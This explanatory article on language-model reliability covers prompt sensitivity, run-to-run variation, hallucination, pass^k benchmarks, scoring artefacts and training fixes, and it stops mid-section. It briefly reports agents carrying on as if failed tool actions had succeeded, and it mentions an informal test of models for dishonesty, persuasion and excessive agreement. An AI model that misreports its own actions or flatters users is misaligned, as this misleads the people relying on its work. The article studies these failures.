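# Prompt sensitivity, hallucination and whether language models can replace human workers

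## What it takes for a model to replace a worker

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, the *prompt*, and writes a continuation of it. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and companies use them to answer customers, draft documents, write software and update records. Whether a model can replace a person in this work depends partly on whether it can do the tasks, but employers also need to know that it will keep doing them when customers word their requests differently, and that they can foresee the kinds of mistakes it will make. Engineers call this *reliability*, the degree to which a system succeeds repeatedly under varied conditions and fails in foreseeable and limited ways.

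*Prompt sensitivity* is a change in a model's output or success when someone rewords or reformats a request without changing its meaning. For example, two customers with the same purchase and circumstances might ask a shop for a refund. One writes, "Can I get a refund for order 12345?" and the other writes, "I'd like my money back on this one." Under the shop's policy, both should get the same answer, and a competent clerk would give it. A model may approve the first request and refuse the second.

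The model may also give a customer two different answers to exactly the same message, which is called *run-to-run variation*. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the hypothetical example of an airline's system that grants a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two. They conclude that customers in the same position get unequal treatment and that the airline may have to defend this in court, which is a realistic concern.

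A model may also cite a refund rule that the company does not have. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is a *hallucination*. A company may have to pay when its chatbot gives a customer a false rule and nobody checks the answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a chatbot on the airline's website had told a bereaved passenger in November 2022 that he could claim a reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket's issue. The airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. The case is not evidence about language models in particular, because the airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and an outdated script could have produced the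 same sentence.

### From a prompt to an action

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In a step called *sampling*, software draws one token according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again. If the reply so far reads "Your refund is", the model might give "approved" a probability of 60% and "not" 25%. Whichever word is drawn becomes part of the input for everything after it, so one draw can determine what the whole reply says.

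A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the random choice of each token favours the most likely ones. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should in principle give the same text, but in practice it often does not. The AI company Thinking Machines gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed on the physicist's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

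The cause is that computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition affects the last digits. That order depends on how many users' requests the server is processing together. A busier server produces very slightly different probabilities, which is enough to change which of two close candidates the model picks as the next word. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines and got 1,000 identical answers. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for a test batch on a smaller model.

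Getting identical output from run to run is a smaller gain than it may seem. A model that reproduces its answer exactly will also reproduce a wrong one, and a reworded request is still a different input, with different probabilities, whatever the server does. Run-to-run variation is also the baseline for judging whether wording has an effect. If a model approves a refund 60% of the time under either of two phrasings, trying each phrasing once will give different results in 48% of trials (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though the wording has no effect. Distinguishing run-to-run variation from sensitivity to wording therefore requires repeated runs of both phrasings.

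So far the model only writes text. To issue the refund, it has to become an *agent*, a language model that uses tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor over many steps. The model writes a command in a fixed format, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there.

Researchers compare agents on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a known correct outcome. Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the company Sierra built an influential one, *τ-bench* (2024). Its retail part has a database of 500 users and 1,000 orders, 15 tools, a written policy and 115 tasks, and a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent has to work out which option saves her more, tell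 her both sums, and enter only the return. Scoring compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the required figures appeared in the conversation. It ignores the agent's manner and the steps it took. This method is quick and objective, but an agent can pass despite breaking a rule, for example by entering the return before the customer has confirmed it.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

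Suppose an agent completes a given task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which researchers call *pass@k*, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed, which Yao and colleagues named *pass^k*, is p^k. If p is 80%, the agent has a pass@5 of 99.97% and a pass^5 of 33% on the same task.

Nobody knows p directly, so researchers run each task n times, count c successes, and calculate the fraction of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. For the airline that grants three refunds in five, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Three pairs contain only successes, so its estimated pass^2 is 30%, and nine contain at least one success, so its estimated pass@2 is 90%. A benchmark score averages such estimates over all tasks.

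An average success rate doesn't show whether a firm can predict which requests an agent will get wrong. Two agents could each handle 60% of refund requests correctly but fail in different ways. If the first always succeeds on 60 types of request out of 100 and always fails on the other 40, its pass^5 and pass@5 are both 60%. If the second has a 60% chance of success on every type, its pass^5 is 8% and its pass@5 is 99%. When a thousand customers write in once each, both agents will fail about 400 of them. But the firm can learn which 40 types the first agent fails on and send those to staff, whereas it has to check everything the second agent does.

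Current models fall between these extremes and vary considerably. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, a collaboration between Microsoft and four universities, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 office tasks, such as refunds, booking changes, insurance claims and requests for IT access, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the best single-attempt score, 66.50%, and a pass^20 (the share of tasks completed in all 20 runs) of 47.53%. If it had a 66.50% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so its successes must be heavily concentrated in tasks it nearly always gets right. Kimi-K3, a model that anyone can download, scored 57.37% on single attempts, only nine points lower, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller downloadable model, completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 10.93% every time.

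Each run starts with the same customer message, although the simulated customer's later replies can vary. The results therefore mostly reflect run-to-run variation, and a test that also reworded the opening message could well produce lower figures.

The right measure for an employer depends on whether there is a way to pick out the good attempt. Programmers often have automatic tests that do this, so an agent that writes one working version in five tries is useful to them. For that work, pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, is a fair guide. A refund desk has no such way to check, so the customer gets the first answer.

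### Errors over several steps

Office tasks usually consist of steps that depend on one another. To issue a refund, for example, an agent has to find the customer, find the order, read the policy, calculate the sum and enter the refund. If every step has to succeed, failures are independent and no mistakes get corrected, then an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a ten-step task 60% of the time (0.95^10) and a twenty-step task 36% of the time. To finish the ten-step task 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

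The 60% figure for ten steps assumes that the agent never corrects a failed step. If it noticed half of its failed steps and retried each of those once, with the same 95% chance of success, the figure would rise to 77%. Uncorrected failures were common in the failed runs that Li and colleagues sorted by main symptom. On average across models, 79.9% of these runs fell under tool use, meaning that the agent did not recover from an error message, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. The share was above 96% for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

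The number of steps alone is still a poor predictor of success. Retail tasks in the same benchmark need 4.4 actions on average and insurance tasks need 4.7, but the average success rate was 58.81% in retail and 33.18% in insurance. Booking tasks need 8.8 actions, yet their success rate was 39.59%, higher than for insurance. Some steps are clearly riskier than others, and familiarity with the type of work seems to matter at least as much as the number of steps. All of these tasks are short by office standards. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of how pass^k falls as tasks take longer, makes the same criticism of τ-bench, whose tasks take minutes.

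### Checked work, unchecked work and the human alternative

How reliable a model must be depends on whether a person checks its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues call checked use *augmentation* and unchecked use *automation*. A programmer can delete a coding assistant's bad suggestion and lose only a minute, and the authors credit this checking with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their faults. An automated customer-service agent that refuses a valid refund does so before anyone can catch the mistake. The authors argue that a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when it works unchecked.

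Many firms would prefer something in between, where the agent settles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person. That requires *abstention*, which means that a model declines to answer or says it does not know, and *calibration*, which means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. An agent that is 95% confident in its wrong refusals will pass the wrong cases to a person.

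A job consists of many tasks, so fully automating one of them is still some way from replacing a worker. Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks what people use Claude for, therefore looks at the share of tasks within each job that Claude does. If refunds take up 40% of a clerk's hours and an agent handles three quarters of them without human checking, that frees 30% of the clerk's hours. A department of ten such clerks could perhaps manage with seven if the volume of work stays the same, but the agent would not be doing any clerk's whole job, and the remaining clerks would handle the harder refunds.

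Models should be compared with human workers rather than held to perfection, since clerks misread policies too. Good figures for human error on these benchmarks are scarce. Rabanser and colleagues cite one for GAIA, a set of research and file-handling questions for AI assistants, on which people typically score above 90%. People could still get several per cent of the questions wrong, and an accuracy figure doesn't show whether the same person would succeed five times in a row. Human errors probably also spread differently, because ten clerks will rarely all misread the same clause, while one model may misread it for every customer the clause applies to.

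A fair comparison includes the cost per request of doing the work, checking it, and redoing the errors that the check catches, plus the loss from errors it misses. The table uses invented figures. A clerk costs $5 per request and gets 2% wrong, while an agent costs $0.50 and gets 10% wrong. A reviewer costs $2 and catches 90% of errors, and each caught error costs $5 to redo.

| Arrangement | Cost per request if a missed error costs $50 | Cost per request if a missed error costs $500 |
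|---|---|---|
| Clerk, unchecked | $6.00 | $15.00 |
| Clerk with reviewer | $7.19 | $8.09 |
| Agent, unchecked | $5.50 | $50.50 |
| Agent with reviewer | $3.45 | $7.95 |

When errors are cheap, the agent costs less than the clerk despite failing five times as often. When errors are expensive, running the agent unchecked is prohibitively expensive, and a reviewed agent's advantage over a reviewed clerk shrinks to 14 cents. The result also depends on the *verification cost*, the human time or money needed to establish whether the output is acceptable. If a review costs $5 instead of $2, as it may when checking a refund means going through the whole file again, the reviewed agent costs $6.45 in the cheap-error case, more than the unchecked clerk.

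Unreliability was the most frequent concern among the 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries interviewed for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. The category covers hallucinations and the burden of checking. A version of Claude conducted the interviews in December 2025, and Claude also classified the concerns. Respondents could raise more than one, and all of them had found AI useful enough to keep using it.

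## Experiments that reword or reformat the same question

To measure prompt sensitivity, researchers take questions with known answers, change the wording or layout while keeping the meaning, and compare a model's scores on the versions. Reported effects range from less than half a percentage point to more than 70 points. Much of that variation depends on which models the researchers chose, what they changed and how they graded the answers.

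### The early experiments

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting. Their prompts label each part of a question, for example with "Passage:" before a text and "Answer:" before the space for the reply. A program called FormatSpread varies the capitals in the labels, the punctuation after them, the spacing between the parts and the style of lists, so "(A)" might become "[A]". It then looks for the formats with the highest and lowest accuracy and reports the difference in accuracy, called the *spread*. Testing every format on every question would take a lot of computation, so the program tries formats on small batches and gives more questions to those that look best or worst.

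On 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, with ten formats each, the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. Later papers often quote 76 points, which was the largest spread found, for the model LLaMA-2-13B. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The spread measures how much accuracy a firm could lose through an unlucky choice of format, and a typical format would lose less.

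In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues changed the wording of the instructions instead. They had GPT-3.5 write more than 200 versions of the instruction for each task, and a person removed the 10 to 16% that were wrong or incoherent. They collected about 6.5 million answers from 20 models on 39 tasks, some as simple as writing a word that doesn't contain the letter "l". On a task about words that sound alike, GPT-3.5 was the best of four OpenAI models under one wording and the worst under another.

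The authors then ranked the models under each wording and measured how well the rankings agreed. For the 25 tasks with machine-written instructions, agreement was weak on ten and strong on only two. They concluded that researchers should test models with many instructions and choose a summary score that suits the purpose. A firm building one product can use the score under its best instruction, because it writes that instruction and can keep it fixed. A developer comparing models for general use needs to know how they perform across many instructions. A refund desk also needs to know how performance varies with wording, because it can settle its own instructions in advance but can't control how customers write.

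Both sets of results come from older models than the ones firms use now. Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5. Mizrahi and colleagues mostly tested open models from the same period, many of them built on LLaMA or T5. These models were often close to the limit of their ability. All the models in the Mizrahi experiment did so badly on the harder tasks that the researchers dropped the five smallest and added an example of the expected answer to every prompt. Rewording a prompt probably causes more failures when a model can barely do the task.

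### Newer models and other kinds of change

Prompts sometimes include a few solved examples before the real question. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates these examples, trying 30 options such as commas, hash signs and question marks. Their main test was MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to science. The accuracy of three small open models varied by 18 to 29 points depending on the separator. Accuracy varied no less for a version of one of these models that was nine times larger.

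OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.59% with "@" between the examples and 32.97% with "?". Its average over all 30 characters was 69.30%, so the score with "?" was unusually low. It was also close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. GPT-4o may have misread the prompt or replied in a format that the scoring software could not read. Customers who ask for refunds don't supply solved examples, so this problem mostly concerns the people who write a firm's prompts, and they can test for it.

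Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, came closer to what customers do by rewording the actual questions. They tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three benchmarks, MMLU, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and AMEGA (clinical cases). They used a Llama model to write two new versions of each benchmark. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but rearranged the sentences, for example from active to passive.

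Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.72 percentage points on average, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.64. On SQuAD, the same changes lowered scores by 3.38 and 2.72 points respectively. Scores on the clinical cases, which are out of 50, fell by 1.25 and 0.54 points. The models' rankings on MMLU hardly changed, but on SQuAD the synonyms moved GPT-4.1-Nano from eighth place to twelfth.

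The figure for synonyms is probably too high, because some replacements changed the meaning. In a question about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", is an established term in psychology. It became "Ladder of necessities", and "Homeostatic regulation" became "Equilibrium regulation". A psychology student might hesitate over these too. The rearranged sentences keep the technical terms, so 1.64 points is a better estimate of how much harmless rewording lowers scores on this exam.

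The paper also reports that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop. But small models had less accuracy to lose. Llama-3.2-1B started at 25.7%, about what guessing would give, and fell by 0.9 points. The pattern looks different when the drop is measured as a share of the score above guessing. By that measure, GPT-OSS-120b lost about 16% and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B lost about 21%. On the other two benchmarks, larger models lost less even without this adjustment.

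Evidence from professional settings is weaker. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 exam questions. Substituting words lowered the "response rate" by about 2 to 3 points, and changing sentence structure lowered it by about 5 to 6. The paper first defines this rate as the share of valid responses but later describes it as accuracy, so it isn't clear which of the two fell. The substitutions were meant to be synonyms, but one replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body's internal sounds) with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. The paper concludes that models this unpredictable are unacceptable in healthcare, but falls of this size in old models don't establish that for current ones.

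*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful numbers for more capable models. The researchers, mostly at Meta, altered questions from widely used benchmarks in four ways. They introduced typos and spacing errors, put extra characters such as quotation marks around the prompt, added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

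| Model | Typos and spacing errors | Extra characters around the prompt | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than half a point, while typos and spacing errors lowered every model's score by at least six. Spelling may therefore be a bigger problem than word choice for a firm whose customers type on their phones. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score much more than the other models' scores, but GPT-5 was set to do almost no reasoning before answering, so these figures may overstate how fragile it is in normal use.

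Reasoning does not reliably fix this sensitivity, though. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tests models that score recorded sequences of actions, found that reasoning made GPT-5.1 more consistent under paraphrase and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent.

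The low figures for paraphrasing also need some caution. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's paraphrase may be easier for another model to process than the original, because the paraphrase uses more standard language. GPT-4o's paraphrases contain few of the omissions, digressions and wrong product names found in customers' messages.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

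Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that prompt sensitivity is largely a product of the way researchers mark answers. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, questions from six benchmarks in 12 templates, which varied the instruction, the labels on the answer options and the reply format. They marked the replies both with the conventional automatic rules and with a model as a judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

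Under *log-likelihood scoring*, one of the conventional rules, the software looks up the probability that the model gives to each option as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable option as the model's choice. The model never writes an answer. This can go wrong when the template specifies the form of the reply. In one of the 12 templates, the reply should be "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. A model that follows this format will start with "I", so the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the start of the reply may have little to do with the option it would name later.

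The other common rule is rigid matching, in which a program compares the words of the reply with those of the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", it gets half credit on one of the benchmarks. A template that leads the model to spell out more numbers will therefore get a lower score, even if the answers are just as correct.

The marking method made a large difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-2 model ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge marked the answers, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Using the judge also made the rankings of the four open models much more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

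By contrast, the two methods gave almost the same results on a mathematics benchmark, where the conventional rules already recognise different ways of writing the same expression. This is good support for the paper's argument, because it shows that better rules can remove the apparent sensitivity without a judge.

The argument also applies to the experiments of 2023. When Hua and colleagues tested a chat version of LLaMA-2, using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 1.8. Sclar and colleagues had mostly compared the probabilities of the allowed answers, a form of log-likelihood scoring. They also checked the written replies and found even larger spreads, but they did this by matching the opening words, which is rigid too. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching for most of their tasks.

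More recent results from Kostić and colleagues, who scored SQuAD answers in several ways, fit the same pattern. Substituting synonyms lowered the average score of their 23 models by about 4.2 points when the answer had to match exactly, and by 1.8 points under a measure that gives partial credit for paraphrased answers.

### What remains under a better judge

Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. To check their judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, with every question asked in all 12 templates. On 27% of questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. That share was 48% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

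The paper presents the 73% as evidence that wording has little effect. That is fair for a benchmark score, because the gains and losses largely cancel out, but it is less reassuring for an employer. If a rewording changes five of 100 refund decisions from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but ten customers get a different outcome. However, twelve templates are a demanding test, and two customers' phrasings would lead to different decisions less often than twelve would. The GPQA replies also came from Gemma-2, a small model that was probably guessing at many of the answers.

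A lenient judge could also hide real differences between templates by accepting both precise answers from one and vague answers from another. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites an assessment of 13 model judges that found they were generally lenient.

Leniency probably explains little in this case. Hua and colleagues told the students to mark ambiguous replies as wrong, and the students' verdicts still agreed closely with the judge's, at 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was lowest on questions about stories, at 0.67, but the students agreed with one another only slightly more on those questions. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge also gave nearly identical scores on ARC-Challenge. These results apply to short answers with a known reference. A judge has much more room for leniency when it marks a report or a customer-service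 conversation.

Sometimes the format is part of the job. In an example from Alkaeed's study, the prompt asks for a diagnosis in a structured form with a field named "answer". After a change in wording, the model gave the right diagnosis but named the field "My answer is". A judge would accept the reply, but a hospital's software would not find the "answer" field. Agents also need exact field names, since a refund command with the wrong one does not issue a refund. Rigid marking measures a real failure in such cases.

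### Separating wording from chance

Some of the answers may have changed because of run-to-run variation rather than wording. Both Hua and colleagues and Kostić and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, but Thinking Machines found that this setting doesn't guarantee identical replies. Neither group reports repeating its prompts to see how often the answers changed when the wording stayed the same.

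Random variation between runs hardly affects average scores on a large test. Suppose a tenth of the 15,858 questions that Kostić and colleagues took from MMLU are toss-ups, which the model gets right half the time. Two runs of the whole test would then typically differ by about 0.2 points. Chance therefore can't account for an average fall of 7.72 points, or even one of 1.64.

Chance matters much more when researchers count individual answers that change. Romanou and colleagues report that changes to the prompt account for more than 25% of the variance in the commercial models' results and about half in most of the open ones. They marked each answer right or wrong, then split the total variance into two parts: differences in difficulty between questions, and changes in the result when the same question was asked with different versions of the prompt. They ran each version only once, so the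 second part also includes run-to-run variation, which is why they describe their figure as an upper bound.

A large share of the variance can also come from very few changed answers. Suppose a model always gets 98 questions out of 100 right and gets each of the other two right under half of the prompt versions. Its accuracy is 99%, which gives a total variance of 0.0099. The two unstable questions contribute 0.005 of that, so about half of the variance comes from 2% of the questions.

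An informal experiment from July 2026 tested 14 models for dishonesty, attempts at persuasion and excessive agreement with the user, using 26 variations of each prompt. The experimenters ran every original prompt 20 times and every variation four times. The models often behaved differently when given the same prompt, and without the 20 repeats the experimenters could easily have blamed those differences on wording. In the test of excessive agreement, the behavior of nearly all the models changed more when the prompt was reworded than when it was repeated. The results of the other two tests were less clear, and few effects held across models. The experiment used only seven original prompts, so its mostly inconclusive results are weak evidence about prompts in general.

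Four runs per variation are also very few. If a model has a 50% chance of some behaviour, there is a one in eight chance that it will show that behaviour in all four runs or in none. With 26 variations and 14 models, such chance results will be common.

Bellibatlu and colleagues included repeated runs in a much larger test, in which 25 models each judged 880 items. Each model judged every item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. They measured how often a model's verdicts matched under identical wording, and subtracted this from how often they matched across the two wordings. If a model gives the same verdict on 97% of items when the instruction stays the same and on 90% when it changes, rewording lowers agreement by 7 points.

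Rewording reduced agreement on all four types of task, and on two of them the loss exceeded the study's threshold for practical importance. The loss was largest when the judge rated a summary's coherence from one to five, about three times as large as on the next most affected task. In the other tasks, the judge chose between two options, such as whether a statement was true or false.

Subtraction can make an inconsistent judge look insensitive to rewording, because a judge that already contradicts itself under identical wording has little agreement left to lose. This happened with a judge run inside agent software. Its agreement with itself fell so far that the measured effect of rewording shrank. The paper therefore doesn't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time.

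A firm needs many runs to find out whether wording affects a particular decision. Suppose its agent approves a certain refund request 60% of the time and a reworded version 50% of the time. The firm would have to run each version about 385 times to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Research on agents has so far used many fewer runs. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), one of the few agent tests to combine paraphrases with repeated runs, ran each combination of model, task and paraphrase three times.

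## Why wording changes a model's answer, and attempts to train the effect away

Two phrasings of a refund request can mean the same thing but reach a model as different sequences of tokens. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, and a series of *layers* recalculates these lists before the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. The model will treat the two phrasings alike only if its layers make their numbers similar or if the remaining difference has little effect on the output.

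### How far apart two phrasings end up

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a mathematical function. Its input is the *hidden state*, the list of numbers at a given layer. Its output is the logarithm of the probability of one particular next token, such as the letter of the correct answer. If h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states for two phrasings, a first-order Taylor expansion estimates the change in output from the slope at h₀:

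log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the *gradient*, which lists how strongly the output responds to each number in h₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the length of g times the distance between h₀ and h₁. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the hidden states are 2 apart, the logarithms differ by at most about 0.2, so one probability is at most 22% higher than the other. If the hidden states are 70 apart, the limit rules out almost nothing, because it allows one probability to be about 1,100 times the other.

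The derivation assumes that the two hidden states are close together, because a slope approximates a function well only over short distances. It also covers a single token rather than a whole reply.

Liu and Chu measured these quantities in 11 open models with up to 4 billion *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests into 12 prompt templates. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. By contrast, ResNet, an image-recognition network, moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they don't draw equivalent prompts together in this way.

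This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. A high limit allows a large difference without causing one, and a distance of 70 may be too great for the approximation to hold. The comparison with ResNet is also uneven because the image vectors were scaled to length one, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling.

They also copied the hidden state from one phrasing into the model while it processed the other. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, doing this three quarters of the way through the network cut the average difference in log probability from 2.49 to 0.73, which is a drop from a factor of about 12 in probability to a factor of about 2. The result confirms that the effect of wording passes through the hidden state. However, it doesn't show why equivalent prompts diverge, because copying would probably bring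 the outputs for two unrelated prompts closer together too.

Some of the measured difference may also come from the templates. Several end after the last answer option, without "Answer:" to prompt the model for a letter. A low probability for the correct letter may then reflect the format. Hua and colleagues identified this problem with log-likelihood scoring.

The paper's more directly useful finding is that, in most cases, typos moved the hidden state more than errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation did, and those errors moved it more than replacing one to three words with equivalents. The paper attributes the larger effect of typos to their breaking familiar words into different tokens. The ranking fits the results of Romanou and colleagues, whose models generally lost more accuracy from typos than from paraphrases.

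### Equal averages, different answers

If some phrasings were simply bad, a firm could deal with wording fairly easily by avoiding them. Sadrieh (2026) tested whether some are in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam. The thesis covers a small model and an 8-billion-parameter model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. Sadrieh trained them on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new types of task, using 5 to 15 human-written phrasings for each.

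The table shows four of the small Llama model's results. For each question, the model gets a statement and has to choose the more plausible of two causes or effects. Wording A includes the question "What's the best option?" and specifies whether the answer should be a cause or an effect. Wording B continues the statement with "because" or "so" and has the model choose between the two options.

| Statement (correct answer) | Wording A | Wording B |
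|---|---|---|
| The man received a parking ticket (the meter had expired) | Wrong | Right |
| My view of the movie screen was blocked (a tall person sat in front) | Right | Wrong |
| I spent the day at the pool (my face got sunburned) | Right | Wrong |
| The couple got engaged (they planned a wedding) | Wrong | Right |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |

The model is equally accurate with both wordings, but every answer changes. These questions are among six that Sadrieh chose because the model's answers to them varied most, so such changes are much less common in the full test.

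Someone who gives a model a single case gets one answer, which may depend on wording they never thought about. Knowing which wording scores best overall is of limited help to them, because it may fail on their case.

To measure how common this is, Sadrieh averaged the gap between the best and worst phrasing for each question, then compared it with the gap between the phrasings' average scores on the whole dataset. In the table, the per-question gap is 100 points and the whole-dataset gap is zero, so all of the variation comes from the combination of phrasing and question. Across the models and test datasets, that combination accounted for 54% of the per-question gap on average. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a text, it accounted for only 15%, because a few phrasings did badly on nearly all the questions.

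The 54% does not mean that 54% of answers change. It depends partly on how many phrasings the test includes, as with the 12 templates that Hua and colleagues used.

### Conflicting updates during training

An obvious remedy is to train a model on several phrasings of each task. During training, software compares the model's output with the correct answer and calculates how much to raise or lower each parameter. These adjustments are also called a gradient, taken with respect to the parameters instead of the hidden state.

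Sadrieh calculated a separate gradient for each phrasing of the same examples. In the small Llama model, 57% of the trainable parameters received opposite adjustments from at least two phrasings, compared with 63% in the larger Llama model. Averaging the small model's gradients, as ordinary training does, cancelled out about a fifth of their size.

The phrasings agree on much of the update, even though they conflict on 57% of parameters. With five phrasings, about the average number in this training, random adjustments would conflict on 94%. The gradients also had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

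To resolve the remaining conflicts, the thesis adapts TIES, a technique for combining separately trained models. The adapted method, Prompt-TIES, works as follows:

1. The software processes the same examples under every phrasing and calculates one gradient per phrasing.
2. In each gradient, it sets the smallest 20% of adjustments to zero.
3. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining adjustments. The sign of the total determines whether the parameter goes up or down.
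4. It averages only the adjustments with that sign and ignores the rest.

If three phrasings give adjustments of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3, ordinary averaging raises the parameter by 0.2, while Prompt-TIES raises it by 0.45. A second version, Prompt-DARE, removes 20% of the adjustments at random, enlarges the rest to compensate, and then follows the same last two steps.

Prompt-TIES made the two small models more consistent. Compared with ordinary training on the same phrasings in shuffled order, it lowered the variance of a question's score across phrasings by 41% for Llama and 55% for Qwen. It also lowered the average score slightly, from 0.522 to 0.500 for Llama and from 0.548 to 0.541 for Qwen. The scores are Rouge-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much a reply's words overlap with the reference answer's.

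The size of the gain depends on how it is measured. The variance figures exclude questions on which the model scored poorly under every phrasing, since constant failure would otherwise count as consistency. If a question counts only when the model matches the reference exactly under at least one phrasing, the reductions shrink to 21% and 40%. When Sadrieh looked only at which listed option the model gave the highest probability, the reductions were 8% and 2%. Much of the improvement may therefore be in how consistently the model writes its answers, and less in how consistently it favours the same option.

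Greater consistency also doesn't guarantee correct answers. On four of the six questions with the most varied answers, the Llama model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under all seven phrasings. Three of those answers were right, but on the question about the engaged couple it always chose the wrong answer, "They took some time apart".

The advantage disappeared in the two larger models. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of added ones. Sadrieh suggests that gradient merging doesn't suit LoRA, but the larger models also had only about a quarter as much variance to remove as the smaller ones. The experiment can't show whether merging would help a large model with all its parameters trained.

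### Other training methods

Another experiment in the thesis is relevant to Liu and Chu's explanation. An existing method called CoIN trains a model to produce similar hidden states for different phrasings of the same question and dissimilar ones for different questions. It normally compares hidden states at the end of the answer. Sadrieh moved the comparison to the end of the prompt, just before the model starts answering, and tested this on the two small models.

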